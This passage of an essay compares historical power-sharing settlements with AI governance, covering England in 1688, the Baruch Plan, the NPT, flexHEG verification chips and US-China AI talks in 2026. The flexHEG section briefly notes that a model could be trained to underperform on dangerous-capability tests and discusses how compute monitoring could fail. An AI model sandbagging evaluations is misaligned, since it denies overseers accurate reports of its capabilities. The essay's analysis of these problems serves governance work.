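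If Levitsky and Way are right, a failed attempt to stop a rising power could make that power harder to remove. The sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect between AI powers might slow a project down. But a government that survived years of cyberattacks and bombing could use them to justify purging its critics, and would have an experienced security service.

### England after 1688

A ruler is more likely to respect limits that make him stronger. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) gives the best-known example. England's Stuart kings were always short of money. Charles I forced wealthy subjects to lend to him, and in 1672 Charles II stopped repaying many of his creditors. Lenders knew that no court could make a king pay, so they lent little or charged high interest.

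In 1688, William of Orange invaded from the Netherlands with the support of many English politicians, and James II fled. Parliament gave the crown to William and his wife Mary on new terms. The king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and Parliament had to meet regularly. From the early eighteenth century, monarchs could no longer dismiss judges for rulings they disliked. North and Weingast argue that lenders now believed the government would repay them because they had allies in Parliament, which controlled taxes. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from as much as 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about 3 per cent in the 1730s.

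A king might welcome this because it could reduce his interest payments. Suppose lenders want an average return of 5 per cent. If they think there is a 10 per cent chance each year that he will take their money and pay nothing, they need to charge almost 17 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, they need only about 6 per cent. With these illustrative risks, the lower rate would cut his interest on a debt of £17 million from about £2.8 million a year to £1 million. William needed money for his war with France more than he needed the freedom to default.

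He also had reason to think Parliament was serious, because its supporters had executed one king in 1649 and driven out another in 1688. The settlement therefore came out of a conflict, and the crown accepted it partly because that conflict might resume.

Economic historians have challenged the evidence. Clark (1996) found no sign that 1688 changed returns on land and other private assets between 1540 and 1800, which suggests that most property was already secure. Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades, rising and falling mainly with wars, which suggests that the new constitution did not quickly reassure investors. Stasavage argues that the constitution was not enough by itself. Lenders charged less when the Whigs, whose supporters included many government creditors, were in control.

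The criticisms weaken the claim that investors trusted the new rules at once, but much of the mechanism still holds. Parliament could make the government pay its debts, and was more likely to do so when its members would lose money from a default. Their financial stake gave them what Madison would have called a personal motive to defend the institution.

The settlement did much less for people outside Parliament. Few adults could vote, and most Irish Catholics lost political rights and much of their land. In 1698, Parliament ended the Royal African Company's monopoly and opened the slave trade to any English merchant who paid a duty. The trade grew under a limited government that protected merchants from royal favouritism but gave no protection to the people they sold, including the captives whom Whatley counted from 1699.

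### Sharing privileges

North and Weingast later developed a more general account of peace among the powerful with the economic historian John Wallis. In *Violence and Social Orders* (North, Wallis and Weingast 2009), they argue that most societies control violence by giving powerful people privileges that they would lose in a war. They call such a society a *natural state*. A king might give one lord the right to tax a port and another the sole right to sell salt. Both lords earn more from these monopolies than they would in an open market, and they lose this income if they fight.

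For example, suppose two lords each hold a privilege that brings in 40 a year in peace. If they fight, each gets 10 a year for two years, after which the winner takes both privileges and earns 80 a year. Over ten years, peace gives each lord 400. If they are equally strong, each can expect 340 from war, so they keep the peace. Now suppose a new weapon gives one of them a 70 per cent chance of winning. He can expect 468 from war, so, as in Powell's model, peace lasts only if his share grows. Giving him 50 a year and the other lord 30 would be enough.

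A settlement of this kind also depends on keeping other people out, since the port and the salt trade would be worth much less to those who control them if they were open to everyone. The book argues that this exclusion holds back economic and political development.

*Violence and Social Orders* (2009) describes an *open access order*, in which anyone may form a company or a party, and competition maintains social order as privileges used to. The book counts about 25 countries, with 15 per cent of the world's people, as open access orders. It lists three "doorstep conditions" for becoming one: the powerful must have the rule of law among themselves, organisations must be able to outlive the people who run them, and control of the military must be consolidated.

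Rights are easier to extend beyond the elite once they work the same way for all its members, rather than depending on ties to the king. Until the nineteenth century, founding an English company with full legal status usually took a royal charter or an act of Parliament, which mostly went to people with connections. An act of 1844 let founders register a company instead. Elites may also support extending rights because they want more customers and partners, or because they fear what a rival might do with the power to grant favours.

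The theory is offered as a conceptual framework that makes no definite predictions, and it uses history for illustration rather than as a conclusive test. Examples of privileges that kept the peace are easy to find, but it is much harder to predict which elites will share them. The changes the theory describes also took generations, which gave merchants, officers and lawyers time to get used to each step. The third condition is also risky during a technological transition, because a state with consolidated control of a decisive weapon might protect everyone's rights or might become impossible to restrain.

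### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to agree on rules for nuclear weapons while it was the only country that had any. On 14 June 1946, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to the plants that produced the explosive material. The authority would also license and inspect all other nuclear activities.

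Much of this came from a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which proposed a clever way to detect cheating. If only the authority could run the plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would only have to find it rather than guess what it was for. The report also proposed spreading the authority's plants among countries, so that no country could gain a great advantage by seizing those on its territory. Baruch added punishments, and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them.

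The Soviet Union replied on 19 June with a plan that put the steps in the opposite order:

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | International control and inspection | A ban on making or using nuclear weapons |
| Later | The United States stops making bombs and gives up those it has | Arrangements for control and enforcement |
| Existing bombs | Remain American until controls work | Destroyed within three months of the ban taking effect |
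| Veto over punishment | None | Remains |

Each side's plan put the steps in an order that would have left the other side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Even after either plan had been fully carried out, Americans would have known how to make a bomb, while Soviet engineers might not have.

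The commission approved a report based on the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the proposal failed in the Security Council. A better order of steps would probably not have saved it. Stalin had made the bomb a top priority after Hiroshima, and he had little reason to trust a body in which the United States could usually count on a majority. The Americans also tested two more bombs in July 1946, during the talks. Smaller, alternating steps would at least have exposed each side to less risk at a time, like Fearon's transfers of land in small pieces. However, the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946, so there was not much to divide into steps.

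### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Twenty-two years later, governments agreed on a less ambitious arrangement that has lasted much longer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It let the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. Every other member promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections.

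In return, the members without nuclear weapons were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five members with them agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now. In 1995, the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason that so few countries have nuclear weapons, because many would not have built them anyway. West Germany and Japan could have made them but had American protection. In the 1970s the United States used its protection of South Korea and Taiwan as leverage to stop their secret weapons programmes. The treaty also gave each member some assurance about its neighbours. Brazil had less reason to want a bomb if inspectors could confirm that Argentina wasn't making one, and the two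 countries set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, before either joined the treaty.

The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have a poor record of keeping their commitment to pursue disarmament. Together they have fewer weapons than at the height of the Cold War, but none has disarmed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. Members can also leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and carried out its first nuclear test three years later.

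Ukraine's experience shows the danger of relying on weak guarantees. When the Soviet Union broke up, about a third of its nuclear arsenal was in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The 1994 agreement did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine, and Russia, the country Ukraine most needed protection from, was one of the guarantors.

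An unequal treaty can last if the weaker parties get something from it and fear the alternative more than the treaty. Whether a similar bargain would work for AI depends partly on inspection. A uranium enrichment plant is large and has few other uses, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that runs a shopping website.

### Chips that can prove what they did

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this, called *flexHEG*. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the *guarantee processor*, which monitors all the data and instructions going in and out. The processor can sign statements about this traffic with a secret key, so that outsiders know the statements are genuine. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the key and could also destroy the AI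 chip. Anyone could inspect the design, since rivals would not trust a device that one of them had made in secret.

Many processors could combine their records into a single claim. Such a claim might confirm that a company used less than a certain amount of computing to train a model, without revealing how much it used or how the model works. Other claims could confirm roughly where a chip is, or that a model scored below some level on a test of dangerous abilities. A rival could check these claims without visiting the site, which would reduce the conflict between openness and security that weakened the proposal for deterrence by sabotage.

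The processors could enforce rules as well as report on compliance. They might block a very large training run unless several governments had approved it, much like the earlier example of five governments that must agree before acting. They could also run a leader's model for a rival, who could use it freely but not copy or change it. This would be a smaller concession than handing over the parameters, and according to the proposal, the leader could make the access irrevocable.

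Nobody has built a complete system of this kind. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to have weaker security and simpler rules. The enclosure would have to withstand the best efforts to break into it by a government with laboratories and plenty of chips to practise on. A developer might also train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. Proving what is inside a drone is harder still, because an army could swap the chip once a war began.

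The devices also provide no information about chips that don't have them. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and each chip performs 10^15 a second. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about 116 days. A government that had hidden 1,000 chips would need more than three years, so it probably wouldn't gain much by cheating. But if better methods made training ten times as efficient, the hidden chips could produce an equally capable model in about 116 days. Inspectors would therefore have to keep lowering the limit or find more of the hidden chips.

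Another problem is who controls the rules. The chips could require regular updates, perhaps every three months, and stop working without them. This would keep security up to date, but whoever supplies the updates could switch off everyone else's AI. Petrie and colleagues expect American export controls to drive some of the early development. A Chinese buyer might reasonably see a chip that needs American updates as a threat. Unless both governments had to approve each update, the buyer would depend on a foreign supplier, much as some West African states relied on foreign gunpowder.

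### Talks between the United States and China

China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed to much less. They held their first official dialogue under the new arrangement in the United States in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Bessent led the dialogue.

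After President Xi's state visit later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called it an "AI dialogue". The American announcement gave no date for opening the incident channel and did not specify which incidents it would cover, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

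For an AI incident channel between the United States and China to work, both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how bad an incident must be before they tell each other, says Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. If officials in Beijing found an American agent in a Chinese power company's computers, they would want to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. A warning from Washington might help, but only if American officials knew what had happened and Chinese officials believed them.

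On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the American government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control.

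Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. An officer who approves every target a machine suggests, at one a second, would arguably satisfy the agreement.

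The two governments had set the formal dialogue, which was separate from the summit, for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. A Caixin opinion article of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month. Whether the officials met on the 27th is unconfirmed.

The talks may still be useful. Chris McGuire, a former American security official whom VOA also quotes, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. In Powell's terms, a side that expects to be stronger later has little reason to accept limits based on its present strength. Neither government has given up anything it would miss, and each could leave tomorrow and lose very little. The White House Accord, which relies on American companies to police themselves, has a similar weakness.

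### Features that recur, and exceptions

Most of the lasting settlements left each important party with some way to punish another for breaking the terms. Parliament could refuse the king money, former rebels kept officers in the new army, and an outside guarantor could step in where neither side was strong enough to enforce the terms itself. People also benefited from keeping these settlements. A lender, a lord who owned a port, or a country under American protection stood to lose something every year if the arrangement collapsed.

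In 1958, Colombia's Liberal and Conservative parties ended a decade of fighting that had killed around 200,000 people. With no outside guarantor, they agreed to alternate the presidency every four years and divide other offices equally, and they kept to this for the full sixteen years. The agreement held because each party could make the country ungovernable if the other cheated. But it shut everyone else out, and exclusion can give people a reason to become strong enough to break a settlement. Guerrilla groups that formed in the 1960s fought the state for decades.

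Inspection matters a great deal when cheating is easy to hide. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union, which helped to sponsor it, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme afterwards and broke the treaty for about twenty years. The treaty has still lasted for over fifty years, so it has done well if the only test is whether a settlement lasts.

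The best evidence that early rules can hold without a war comes from Antarctica. In 1959, twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to ban military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent. The treaty left their territorial claims as they were and let each party inspect any other's stations at any time. It held through the rest of the Cold War and remains in force. The parties agreed before anyone had found anything there worth fighting a war over. A country that cheated would have gained only a remote military base, whereas the first government to reach a decisive lead in AI may expect to gain far more.
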